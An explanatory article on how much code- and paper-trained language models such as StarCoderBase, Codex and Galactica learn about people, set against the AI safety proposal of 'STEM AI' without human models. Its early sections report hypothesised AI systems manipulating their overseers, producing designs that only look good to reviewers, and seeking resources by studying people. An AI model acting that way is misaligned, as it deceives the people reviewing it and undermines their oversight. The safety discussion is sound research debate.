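# What Models Trained on Code and Scientific Data Know About People

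## Why does it matter what a code or science model knows about people?

Most language models learn from general web text. Other models learn mainly from technical material, such as source code (StarCoder), scientific papers (Galactica), or records of molecules and proteins. They are built to write programs, summarise research or propose new compounds. But people wrote the code and the papers and decided which molecules to make, so the data carries traces of how people talk, think and behave. How much of this a model picks up matters for a proposal from AI safety research, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm, to build AI that is very strong in technical fields but has little or no model of humans.

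### The case for AI without human models

In this debate, a human model is whatever a system uses internally to predict what people think, want or do. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave several reasons to be wary of human models in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Safety researchers at the time mostly favored approaches that used human models. Human values are hard to write down, so the usual plan was to have the system learn them from what people say, do and approve of.

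Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first run it on made-up city data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the system has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good is probably good. If it has one, it may have found a design that appeals to the engineers, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. Human review then loses much of its value as an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that high marks become weaker evidence of learning. They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem, because engineers who keep debugging a system until its designs pass review also select, though less strongly, for designs that only look good.

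The rest of Kumar and Garrabrant's case is mostly about bugs. An AGI may depart from its design through ordinary programming errors, and they expect the worst outcomes when the system holds detailed information about human preferences. If a bug reversed the sign of the objective, a system meant to solve puzzles would do something pointless, but a system with an accurate picture of what people value would aim at what they most dislike. OpenAI had a small accident of this type in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward. Raters had instructions to score sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else, in natural English.

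Later discussion returns most often to the risk of manipulation. A good psychological model of people helps a system predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that models people accurately would need little change to become one that manipulates them. One reader objected that this argument is too broad, since a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve has not come close to building a machine for committing the perfect crime. The objection seems fair for narrow tools, but less so for models that imitate human psychology in general. *HumanLLM* (2026), which trains language models to simulate human patterns of thought, including biases and unhealthy ways of coping, warns that simulating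 people this closely makes a model more capable of social engineering. This warning is a judgement about risk rather than an experimental result.

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a more specific version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it does not reason about anything else. Such a model should be much less able to trick its operators, and solving problems like protein folding is valuable enough that the restriction might be worth accepting. But Hubinger warned that a model that reasons only about technical questions could still build a second model that reasons about other things. He also noted that STEM AI could not help align later, more general systems with human wishes, because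 it would know nothing about people. The technology it produced might still make those systems easier to build.

*Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an older, related idea. The "genie" is an AI that understands material objects extremely well, but its designers stop it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list of simple models allows. One design would need to reliably detect every attempt to model a human or anything that humans partly affect. A commenter on the site doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety.

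### The reply from oversight

The main reply is that human oversight, which many researchers regard as the best protection, itself teaches a system about people. Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in a conversation that Rob Bensinger published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021). If engineers grade only a system's results, such as whether its proof is valid, the grades may contain little information about the engineers. If they also grade its reasoning, every correction contains information about what they notice and approve of, which the system learns as it learns to satisfy them.

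Without feedback on its reasoning, a system must find its own way of reasoning, which may be alien and hard to follow. Shah guessed that such feedback might put ten times as much information about humans into a physics system, though he admitted to making up the number. For a sales or marketing system, he thought the increase would be about 1%, because the task already requires a model of customers. He concluded that the choice of task matters more than the method of training.

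By then Garrabrant had explained more precisely what he meant by "close". He worried mainly that an inspector could not tell modelling people from manipulating them, and less that a system would slide from one into the other. With twenty years of effort, he thought, researchers might learn to distinguish a model reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people. He saw no hope of separating honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning at the same level of ability. A flat ban on human modelling would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on its misuse. Shah was more optimistic about inspection, and he found the STEM approach more frightening at very high levels of intelligence. A system with its own goals would seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could learn about people quickly once it started.

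The proposal depends on whether a model that learns from technical material really ends up ignorant of people, and neither side settled that question. Kumar and Garrabrant had doubts themselves, because a transit system is for human passengers and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. They expected an AI to be far less likely to form models of people if it learned in a computer-generated world than if it learned from human text and video. Code and scientific papers fall somewhere between the two.

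### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, set to random values. It receives a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers of general-purpose models repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. Nobody writes in rules about grammar or people. A fact about human life gets into the weights if it makes the data easier to predict.

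Choosing the training data is therefore one way to limit what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful filtering of that data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after its release. The data may also affect more than what a model knows. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, suggest that pretraining on human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives.

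Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. Most developers then fine-tune it by training it for a shorter time on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as examples of helpful answers. People write or rate many of those examples, so fine-tuning adds new information about people. Testing the base model therefore makes it easier to tell what the model learned from its pretraining data.

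The label "code model" can mislead, because such a model may have learned from more than code. If developers train a model from scratch, starting from random weights, on a restricted corpus (training data deliberately limited to chosen domains), whatever it has learned came from that corpus. Often, though, they use continued pretraining, which means taking a model that has already learned from general text, including the web, and training it further on code or papers. A model can also learn indirectly from general text through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's data may look purely technical even though a general model wrote it.

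### Four kinds of knowledge about people

"Knowledge" here means ability: what a model can do with language, facts, predictions or identities.

| Kind of knowledge | Example question |
|---|---|
| Competence in a human language | Which is correct: "The letters from my sister are late" or "The letters from my sister is late"? |
| Facts about human life | What do guests usually bring to a birthday party, a present or a ladder? |
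| Prediction of what people mean, feel or judge | Maya cooked all day for friends who never came. How does she feel that evening? |
| Recognition of particular people or groups | Which of these two programmers wrote this function? |

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might write correct English without knowing what happens at a birthday party, or recognise a programmer from layout habits without knowing any English. Prediction matters most for concerns about manipulation, although a system without language would have few ways to act on its predictions. Recognition would help a system adapt to a particular target. Stereotypes are a mixed case, because a model that expects a nurse to be a woman has learned something about how people write and judge, even when it is wrong about the nurse.

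### How researchers test a base model

A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Researchers therefore look at its probabilities. In the simplest test, a likelihood comparison, they feed in both versions of the sentence about the letters and record which one gets the higher probability.

Multiple-choice questions come in two main formats. In cloze scoring the tester appends each answer to the question separately and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

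score of an answer = sum of log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the score, so testers usually correct for length. They may divide by the number of tokens, as in *Models Know Models Best* (2026), or bytes, as in *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense across more than 100 languages. In lettered scoring, the tester lists the options as A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the letters after the word "Answer:". The model must match a letter to an option earlier in the prompt, and it may fail to do so even if it has the relevant knowledge. A few solved examples at the start of the prompt help show the model what the task is. Some testers also reverse the order of the options to detect a preference for one position, as in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness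 Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026).

How tests are scored and how their results are combined can change conclusions about what a corpus teaches. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six Norwegian models that differed only in their pretraining data. They compared two setups, one using cloze scoring and the other lettered scoring, which also combined the results differently. The setups put twelve of the fifteen possible pairs of models in a different order, and the corpus that came first under one came last under the other. In Norwegian and Finnish, the two languages whose tests came in both formats, they found cloze scoring preferable for small models and lettered scoring more competitive for larger ones. A low lettered score from a small code model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge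 being tested.

To test what a model can recognize about people, researchers often train a small, separate classifier. They run texts through the model, record its activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction), and train the classifier to predict a label from them, such as the author's first language. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about the label, though the model may not use it. Because the classifier also learns from its own labelled examples, careful experimenters repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, or on simple word counts, and compare the results.

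All of these scores need to be compared with chance level, the score that guessing would give, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A common rescaling, (score − chance) / (1 − chance), puts guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 1, so 40% on four-option questions becomes 0.2. The baseline is higher when groups are uneven. If 80% of the texts come from one group, a program that always names that group scores 80%. Lucky scores are also more likely on short tests. Guessing reaches 30% or more about one time in seven on 100 four-option questions, but practically never on 10,000.

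### Four explanations for a good score

A model described as a code or science model may score well above chance on questions about everyday life because it inherited the knowledge from a general model. This is the easiest explanation to check. If the developers started from a model trained on web text, or used one as a teacher, the score is little evidence of what a model can learn from code or papers. Training from scratch on data that no general model wrote rules this explanation out.

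Another possible source of this knowledge is embedded natural language, the human language inside technical data, such as code comments and documentation, discussions of bugs, abstracts, and notes in molecular databases. A programmer writing a restaurant booking system may mention that guests cancel late and that small children need high chairs. Developers can delete such text and retrain the model, but comments also help a model connect code with its purpose.

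The training data may also include questions like those in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data contamination, in which a model has trained on the same questions used to evaluate it, as one reason many common tests give limited insight. Technical sources are more likely to contain test questions than they seem, because programmers keep quizzes and test files in public code repositories, and papers about language models print sample questions. Questions that only resemble those in the test can also raise a score by teaching the model the format.

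The remaining explanation is structure, meaning the regularities of the technical data apart from any prose in it. A payroll program encodes the working week even after someone deletes every comment, and a chemist's choice of which compounds to make reflects habit and training as well as chemistry. This explanation is the most awkward one for anyone who hopes to build STEM AI. Developers can start from random weights, strip out the comments and remove the quizzes, but they can't remove the structure of code and molecules, because that is what they want the model to learn.

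## What do models trained on source code know about people?

Many well-known code models are poor evidence of what code alone can teach, because they were built from models already trained on general text. Codex, the OpenAI model behind early versions of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, descends from GPT-3, and Meta made Code Llama by training its general model Llama 2 further on code. Either model may know what guests bring to a birthday party, but it could have learned this from the general text.

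### Where code models start

Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, compared three models and recorded where each got its knowledge of natural language. Codex got it from GPT-3. PolyCoder, which they trained, and CodeParrot both started from random weights and learned English from comments in the code.

CodeGen-Multi, from the software company Salesforce, is easy to misclassify because it appears in comparisons beside code models that started from random weights. It was trained first on the Pile, a large public collection of mixed text with some code, and only then on more code in six programming languages (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, *StarCoder*, 2023). *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance, 2025) describes the origins of several other models in the table.

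| Model | Starting point | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (12 billion weights) | GPT-3 | 100 billion tokens |
| CodeGen-Multi | A first stage on the Pile | Code in six languages |
| Code Llama | Llama 2 | 0.5 to 1 trillion tokens, mostly code |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5 | Over 5.5 trillion tokens related to code |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek-V2 | 6 trillion tokens, 30% natural language |
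| CodeParrot | Random weights | 26 billion tokens of Python |
| PolyCoder | Random weights | 39 billion tokens in 12 programming languages |
| StarCoderBase | Random weights | 1 trillion tokens from code repositories |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Random weights | 2 trillion tokens, 13% natural language |
| StarCoder2 | Random weights | 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, mainly from code repositories |
| OpenCoder | Random weights | 2.5 trillion tokens, 10% web pages about code |
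| Seed-Coder | Random weights | 6 trillion tokens, the first trillion from web pages about code and mathematics |

### The Codex experiment

One of the boldest claims about common sense in code models is based on Codex, which is in the top half of that table. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (Madaan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compares Codex with two sizes of GPT-3, Davinci and Curie, on three tasks that involve no programming. In the first, the model is given an everyday goal, such as baking a cake, and has to work out the steps and which steps must come before others. In the second, it is given a description of a process such as photosynthesis and has to track where each ingredient is after every step, such as water moving from the soil to the roots and then to the leaf. In the third, it is given a belief and an argument, such as "factory farming should not be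 banned" and "factory farming feeds millions", and has to produce a chain of ideas that connects them.

Madaan and colleagues had Codex answer in Python. The answers to such tasks are usually graphs, meaning items joined by arrows. A graph written as a long list of pairs is unlike most text a language model has seen, but the same graph written as a program resembles what a code model was trained on. For the goal of serving pot pies, each step becomes a variable with a name like "take_pies_out_to_cool", and further lines state which steps follow it. Codex saw between 3 and 30 solved examples in this form, then completed an unfinished program for a new goal, such as making hot green tea. GPT-3 received the same examples with the graphs written as text.

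| Task | Codex, Python | Davinci, text | Curie, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting everyday steps in order (F1) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 10.6 |
| Tracking things through a process (F1) | 63.0 | 58.0 | 36.1 |
| Argument graphs that support the correct side (%) | 23.7 | 10.8 | 1.3 |

F1 combines precision (how many of the model's answers are right) with recall (how many of the right answers it finds), and a perfect score is 100. Codex led on all three measures, though less clearly when the models had to write whole scripts from scratch. On that task, Codex's wording was slightly closer to the human-written scripts, but Davinci's graphs were closer in shape. Three of the researchers also compared 20 examples without knowing which model had produced which graph. They preferred Codex's argument graphs for correctness 38% of the time and Davinci's 18%, but for scripts the figures were 27% and 23%.

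These results cannot show that code alone teaches common sense, because GPT-3 had learned from general text before OpenAI trained Codex on code. Madaan and colleagues write that tasks of this kind depend on the natural-language knowledge a model already has. They also acknowledge that they could only guess at the training data, because OpenAI's documentation does not fully describe it. Their check suggests that Codex had kept a good deal of general knowledge. It predicted the text of 30 Wikipedia pages better than Curie, one of OpenAI's general models, though worse than Davinci. Codex's average penalty per token was 2.71, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 7%. The penalty was 2.25 for Davinci (about 11%) and 3.32 for Curie (about 4%).

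Much of the advantage also came from the format. In a separate comparison, whose GPT-3 figures differ somewhat from the main results, Madaan and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on both models. On the task of ordering steps, GPT-3 (Davinci) scored 43.1 with text prompts and 49.3 with Python prompts, while Codex scored 44.5 with text and 56.5 with Python. Codex therefore led by only 1.4 points when both models answered in text. On the argument graphs it kept a clear lead even in text, with 18.2% on the correct side against 7.1% for GPT-3, so format does not explain everything. Still, the simplest reading is that the knowledge that pies cool before anyone serves them came from GPT-3, and that training on code made Codex better at writing such knowledge down as a structure.

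A proper test would give these tasks to a model trained from random weights on code alone. PolyCoder would have suited this test, because Xu and colleagues trained it only on files in each project's main programming language, which leaves out most separate documentation and all the discussion around the code. But they tested it only on predicting code and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in which an English comment describes the function to write. PolyCoder solved 5.6% of these on the first attempt, while GPT-Neo, a model of the same size trained on the Pile, solved 6.4%.

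That is some evidence that PolyCoder could use English instructions, although function names and code structure may have helped. Following instructions about lists and numbers doesn't show whether it knew anything about people. The model was small, with 2.7 billion weights, and Xu and colleagues stopped training it after about six weeks on a single machine, while it was still improving.

### StarCoderBase: general knowledge and reading

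StarCoderBase offers much better evidence. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released the model in 2023 with 15.5 billion weights. Its training data came entirely from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed material from GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss code. BigCode trained it on 1 trillion tokens of source files, bug discussions, records of code changes, and notebooks that mix code with explanation. BigCode then trained a second version, StarCoder, on another 35 billion tokens of Python.

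StarCoderBase was trained from scratch, so it did not inherit its knowledge of people from a general model. The natural language embedded in its training data can explain that knowledge, since Li and colleagues put ordinary language at roughly a fifth of the training tokens. They tried to remove personal details by replacing names, email addresses and passwords with placeholders and the usernames in each discussion with numbers, but they kept the conversations themselves.

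Li and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects across the humanities, the social sciences, science and technology. Each model saw five solved examples first. They tested reading with CoQA, which gives the model a passage and a series of linked questions about it. CoQA answers are scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. If the reference is "her older brother" and the model answers "brother", precision is 1, recall is one third and F1 is 0.5. The general models in the comparison were LLaMA, from Meta, and GPT-NeoX, from the nonprofit EleutherAI.

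| Model | Weights (billions) | MMLU | MMLU above chance | CoQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi | 16 | 27.8% | 4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 32.9% | 11% | 0.73 |
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 | 34.2% | 12% | 0.67 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 | 35.1% | 13% | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 | 46.9% | 29% | 0.73 |

The fourth column uses the rescaling from the previous section, which gives (34.2 − 25) / 75 = 0.12 for StarCoderBase and (46.9 − 25) / 75 = 0.29 for LLaMA-13B. After this correction for guessing, StarCoderBase has about two fifths of LLaMA-13B's knowledge, rather than the almost three quarters it seems to have on the raw scores. Its raw score is what a model would get if it knew the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest.

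Luck cannot explain a nine-point lead over guessing on a test with more than 14,000 questions. But Li and colleagues published only the total, and MMLU includes subjects such as computer science and mathematics, where a code model has an obvious advantage. Those subjects probably do not account for the whole lead. If they made up a quarter of the test and StarCoderBase guessed on everything else, it would need about 62% on them to reach its total, well above LLaMA-13B's overall score. More likely, it knew a little about many subjects and more about a few.

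Contamination is another possibility. Li and colleagues deleted files containing material from several programming tests and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but they did not screen for MMLU or CoQA.

A model trained on general data before code may still know little, and what it does know cannot be credited to code. CodeGen-Multi was trained on the Pile before it specialised in code, yet it did worse than StarCoderBase on both tests. GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the Pile without the later stage on code, scored five points higher than CodeGen-Multi on MMLU. CodeGen-Multi may have lost some general knowledge when it specialised, but the models also differ in size and training, so the scores cannot establish this.

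The gap on CoQA is narrower, with StarCoderBase scoring 0.67 and LLaMA-13B 0.73. CoQA requires fewer stored facts than MMLU because the answers are in the passage, but a model still has to follow English sentences and keep track of who "she" is from one question to the next. StarCoderBase learned English from bug reports and documentation, so this is perhaps its most surprising result. It suggests that reading ability transfers from technical text more easily than facts do.

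Results on GSM8K support this, and here Li and colleagues had removed the questions from the training data. A typical problem asks how many loaves a bakery has left after a day of sales and returns. When the models reasoned in English, StarCoderBase solved 8.4% of the problems, LLaMA-7B 11.0% and LLaMA-13B 17.8%. When they wrote a Python program for the computer to run, StarCoderBase solved 21.5%, LLaMA-7B 10.5% and LLaMA-13B 16.9%. To write a correct program, the model must work out from the English who sold what to whom. Like Codex, StarCoderBase did better when it could answer in code, so a test that accepts only prose may understate what a code model has learned.

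### Stereotypes and offensive language

StereoSet measures whether a model's predictions follow stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item is a sentence with a gap and three words that could fill it. In a sentence describing "our housekeeper", for example, one word fits a stereotype (Mexican), one goes against it (Italian) and one makes no sense (computer). The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model rates the stereotypical word as more likely than the anti-stereotypical one, so a score of 50 means no preference either way. The language model score is the percentage for which it ranks a meaningful word above the senseless one, and 100 is best.

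A third figure, the idealized context association test (ICAT) score, combines them:

ICAT = language model score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

The last factor is 1 for a model that picks the stereotype half the time and 0 for a model that always picks it. StarCoderBase had a language model score of 86.18 and a stereotype score of 55.53. The smaller of 55.53 and 100 − 55.53 is 44.47, so its ICAT score is 86.18 × 44.47 / 50 = 76.65. LLaMA-13B had a language model score of 87.62 and a stereotype score of 63.40, so its ICAT score is 87.62 × 36.60 / 50 = 64.14. CodeGen-Multi's is 67.55. Choosing at random would give 50.

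Li and colleagues also ran CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model finds the more stereotypical of two versions of a sentence more likely. The table gives stereotype scores from both tests. For CrowS-Pairs, they label the model StarCoder, their name for the version with extra Python training.

| Test and topic | StarCoderBase / StarCoder | LLaMA-13B | CodeGen-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
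| StereoSet, profession | 53.2 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| StereoSet, race | 56.5 | 64.9 | 60.6 |
| StereoSet, religion | 55.7 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| StereoSet, overall | 55.5 | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 50.8 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race or colour | 64.0 | 69.0 | 61.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 54.0 | 72.4 | 48.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, sexual orientation | 72.6 | 73.8 | 67.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 74.3 | 76.2 | 54.3 |
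| CrowS-Pairs, disability | 81.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 61.9 | 67.8 | 59.1 |

StarCoderBase had a language model score of 86 on StereoSet, against LLaMA's 88, so it could tell sensible sentences about people from senseless ones almost as well as a model trained on general text. Its stereotypes were much weaker, with an overall lean of 5.5 points from neutral, compared with LLaMA's 13.4. Li and colleagues point out that poor language modelling therefore cannot explain the low stereotype scores.

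That is right, but rejecting "computer" as a description of a housekeeper takes very little social knowledge. A model that writes fluent English but never learned which nationality people associate with housekeeping would also score 50. StereoSet therefore cannot distinguish a model that learned a stereotype and does not follow it from one that never learned it. StarCoderBase seems at least as likely never to have learned the stereotype, because programmers seldom discuss housekeepers.

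The CrowS-Pairs results are less reassuring. StarCoder was nearly neutral on gender and age, but it favored stereotypes as strongly as LLaMA-13B on disability and almost as strongly on religion and sexual orientation. The disability score comes from only 60 pairs, but the model chose the stereotypical version in 49 of them, which would almost never happen by chance. So the model had picked up some common prejudices from technical material, including prejudices about groups that have little to do with programming. Its religion scores on the two tests were very different, 55.7 and 74.3, and Li and colleagues don't explain why, so neither test alone is a safe guide to which stereotypes a code model holds.

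Li and colleagues tested for offensive language with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead models to write something unpleasant. Each model continued 10,000 of them by up to 128 tokens. An automatic classifier flagged 0.42% of StarCoderBase's continuations as toxic, 0.74% of LLaMA-13B's and 0.21% of CodeGen-Multi's. A list of offensive words, which can also catch innocent uses, matched 1.12%, 1.43% and 0.82% respectively. StarCoderBase's vocabulary evidently includes such words, and Li and colleagues warn that it can generate offensive or discriminatory text.

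### Reasoning and conversation

Li and colleagues also ran StarCoderBase on the reasoning tasks in HELM, a large suite of language model tests. Ranked by average position, it came fourth of 16 models and first among those with public weights, ahead of some ten times its size. They suggest that the mixture of code and natural language in its training data helped.

Much of StarCoderBase's ranking comes from tasks about symbols. It scored 85.4% on completing sequences of nested brackets, the best result of any model, and 44.0% on a test of abstract patterns, where OPT, a general model from Meta with 175 billion weights, scored 22.5%. Its results were less impressive on tasks closer to human affairs. On bAbI, which asks simple questions about short stories in which people move around and pick things up, it scored 50.4%, almost the same as OPT (50.7%). On questions from the LSAT, the American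 law school entrance exam, it scored 19.0%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. On choosing which of two legal cases better supports an argument, it scored 53.2%, barely above the 50% chance level. General models did not do much better on the two legal tasks (OPT scored 22.0% and 53.2%), so these tests were too hard for most models of the time to reveal differences in what they knew.

The finding closest to social behaviour is informal. Developers normally fine-tune a base model before anyone can talk to it, but Li and colleagues found that they could skip this step with StarCoder by placing a long script at the start of its input. The script, adapted from one by the AI company Anthropic, describes an assistant that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". It then gives sample conversations, most of them about programming.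 In one, a user thanks the assistant and gets a polite reply. In another, the assistant declines to say whether it would rather have pizza or a burger for lunch, then writes a program that picks one at random.

The result was a "somewhat capable yet brittle technical assistant", which surprised the researchers. In a published example, a user asked for a function that gives today's date, and the model began with "Sure thing" before writing the code. When asked to list the prime numbers between 20 and 30, it wrote a program to find them instead. Li and colleagues report that the assistant sometimes proposed wrong solutions, stated wrong facts and made offensive comments.

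Much of this behaviour came from the script, which showed the model how a polite assistant behaves. But the model still had to recognise the pattern, keep to its own role and respond to new requests, and it had not learned to do so from assistant conversations. It probably learned some of this from bug discussions on GitHub, in which one person describes a problem and others reply. The training data marked who was speaking. Li and colleagues also gave StarCoderBase the opening of such a discussion, in which a user complains that a program has run out of memory. The model continued as a second participant, opened with "Hi" and advised the user to check what else was using the graphics card. Someone who wanted a code model without social conventions would have to remove these discussions, and would lose a good source on how programmers solve problems.

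Li and colleagues did not test everyday common sense or the ability to infer what a person in a story feels, wants or is likely to do next. They also did not check whether StarCoderBase could recognise individual programmers or groups of programmers from their code. They tested knowledge, reading and stereotypes only in English, and call for future work on other natural languages. The results therefore provide the most evidence about language competence, some about factual knowledge, and very little about predicting human behaviour.

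### Newer models that started from random weights

Developers have since trained better code models from random weights, but they have also added more ordinary language to the data. BigCode's successor to StarCoderBase, StarCoder2, has versions with 3, 7 and 15 billion weights. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a training set four times as large as the first one. It includes documentation, programmers' reviews of each other's changes, and other natural-language datasets about mathematics, coding and reasoning. The benchmarks listed in the paper's introduction cover programming, school mathematics, security and harmful text. They don't include MMLU, CoQA or tests of social reasoning, so they can't be compared directly with StarCoderBase's scores for knowledge and reading.

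A tenth of OpenCoder's training data comes from web pages about code. DeepSeek-Coder's training data is 13% natural language, in English and Chinese. ByteDance researchers compare both models with Seed-Coder, but only on programming tasks.

Seed-Coder, an 8-billion-weight model, shows how loosely people now use the phrase "trained on code." Its first trillion training tokens came from web pages related to code or mathematics. To find the pages about code, ByteDance's researchers trained a simple classifier and ran it over Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web. On their validation data, the classifier found 99% of the relevant pages, but only 45% of the pages it selected were relevant. Language models then scored the selected pages for quality. Shopping sites tended to score well because of their tidy formatting, while forums tended to score badly, so the team adjusted its thresholds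 for each type of site to keep a balance. A corpus that draws on shops and forums can teach a model a lot about people, even if every page relates to code.

ByteDance's researchers also used a general chatbot model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, to help choose Seed-Coder's training code. It graded about 222,000 code files, and the researchers trained a smaller model to reproduce its grades across the rest of GitHub, then discarded roughly the worst tenth. This is a weaker influence than distillation, because DeepSeek-V2-Chat wrote none of the training text. But one grading criterion was a reasonable number of comments, so the filter favoured files in which programmers explain their code in ordinary language.

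Two other versions of Seed-Coder are unsuitable as evidence. Language models wrote most of the roughly 3 million examples used to train the instruction-following version, and the reasoning version learned partly from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a general model.

ByteDance evaluated Seed-Coder on writing, completing, editing and reasoning about code, and on repairing real software, but not on general knowledge, common sense or social reasoning. StarCoderBase's 2023 results may understate what a newer code model knows about people, because StarCoder2 processed more than three times as many tokens as StarCoderBase and Seed-Coder six times as many, with more ordinary language among them. The weights of both newer models are public, so other researchers could measure the difference without training a new model.

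## What do models trained on scientific papers know about people?

Scientific papers are closer to ordinary writing than code is, and some of them are about people. Psychiatrists describe how patients talk about grief, and public health researchers ask why some parents refuse vaccines. A model trained on papers should therefore learn more about people than a code model does, unless its developers first remove the papers about people.

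Most of the evidence comes from Galactica, which Meta built to store and combine scientific knowledge. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five versions, with 125 million to 120 billion weights, trained from scratch on the same data. The paper gives scores for individual exam subjects, which BigCode did not publish for StarCoderBase, so readers can see where the model's knowledge of people was strong or weak.

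### What Galactica learned from

Galactica's corpus has 106 billion tokens, and Meta went through it a little more than four times during training.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and abstracts | 88 | 83.0% |
| Code | 7 | 6.9% |
| Reference material | 7 | 6.5% |
| Databases of molecules, proteins and similar | 2 | 2.0% |
| Selected web pages | 1 | 1.0% |
| Questions and tasks in a set format | 0.4 | 0.3% |
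| Other | 0.2 | 0.2% |

The papers included 18 billion tokens of full texts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine that covers every academic field. Taylor and colleagues dropped its papers in psychology, business, art, economics, geography, history, political science, philosophy and sociology. They also dropped journals with words like "law", "politics" or "religion" in their names. They did this because of the papers' quality, not to keep the model ignorant of people, but someone with that aim might try a similar filter first.

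Galactica could still learn about people from other parts of its corpus. Biomedical articles and abstracts made up another 28 billion tokens, and biomedical research includes psychiatry, nursing and public health. OSF, a preprint service popular with psychologists and social scientists, supplied 428 million tokens. The reference material included 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, nearly 5% of the corpus, along with textbooks and discussions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The Stack Exchange selection covered academic life, health, economics and cognitive science as well as physics and programming. The corpus left out most of the ordinary web, including social media. Taylor and colleagues point out that social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a general model from Google.

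### Exam questions about society

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the largest Galactica model scored 74.3% in high-school psychology, 72.6% in sociology and 75.0% in US foreign policy, without being shown any solved examples. These are high scores for a model whose developers had filtered psychology, sociology and political science papers out of one of their main sources of training data.

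Taylor and colleagues compare Galactica with four general models. It beats two of them, OPT and BLOOM, by wide margins in almost every subject, but those margins mean little. OPT and BLOOM both scored 0.0% on jurisprudence. That part of the test has 108 questions, so a model that guessed would get about 27 right and would have about a one in 30 trillion chance of getting none right. On high-school European history, OPT scored 6.7% and BLOOM 4.8%. A lack of knowledge alone can't explain scores this far below chance. Something probably went wrong in the format of the questions or the way the researchers read off the answers, and the same fault may have lowered the two models' other scores.

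The other two, Gopher and Chinchilla, are general models from DeepMind with 280 billion and 70 billion weights. Their scores look normal, so they make a fairer comparison. It is still uneven, because their prompts included five solved examples before each question and Galactica's included none.

| Subject (% correct) | Galactica 30B | Galactica 120B | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 68.8 | 74.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
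| Sociology | 65.7 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 91.0 |
| US foreign policy | 64.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 92.0 |
| Marketing | 70.5 | 76.5 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| World religions | 44.4 | 64.9 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| High-school government and politics | 58.5 | 61.7 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Human sexuality | 56.5 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 86.3 |
| Moral disputes | 50.3 | 56.6 | 66.8 | 77.5 |
| Moral scenarios | 24.1 | 24.2 | 40.2 | 36.5 |
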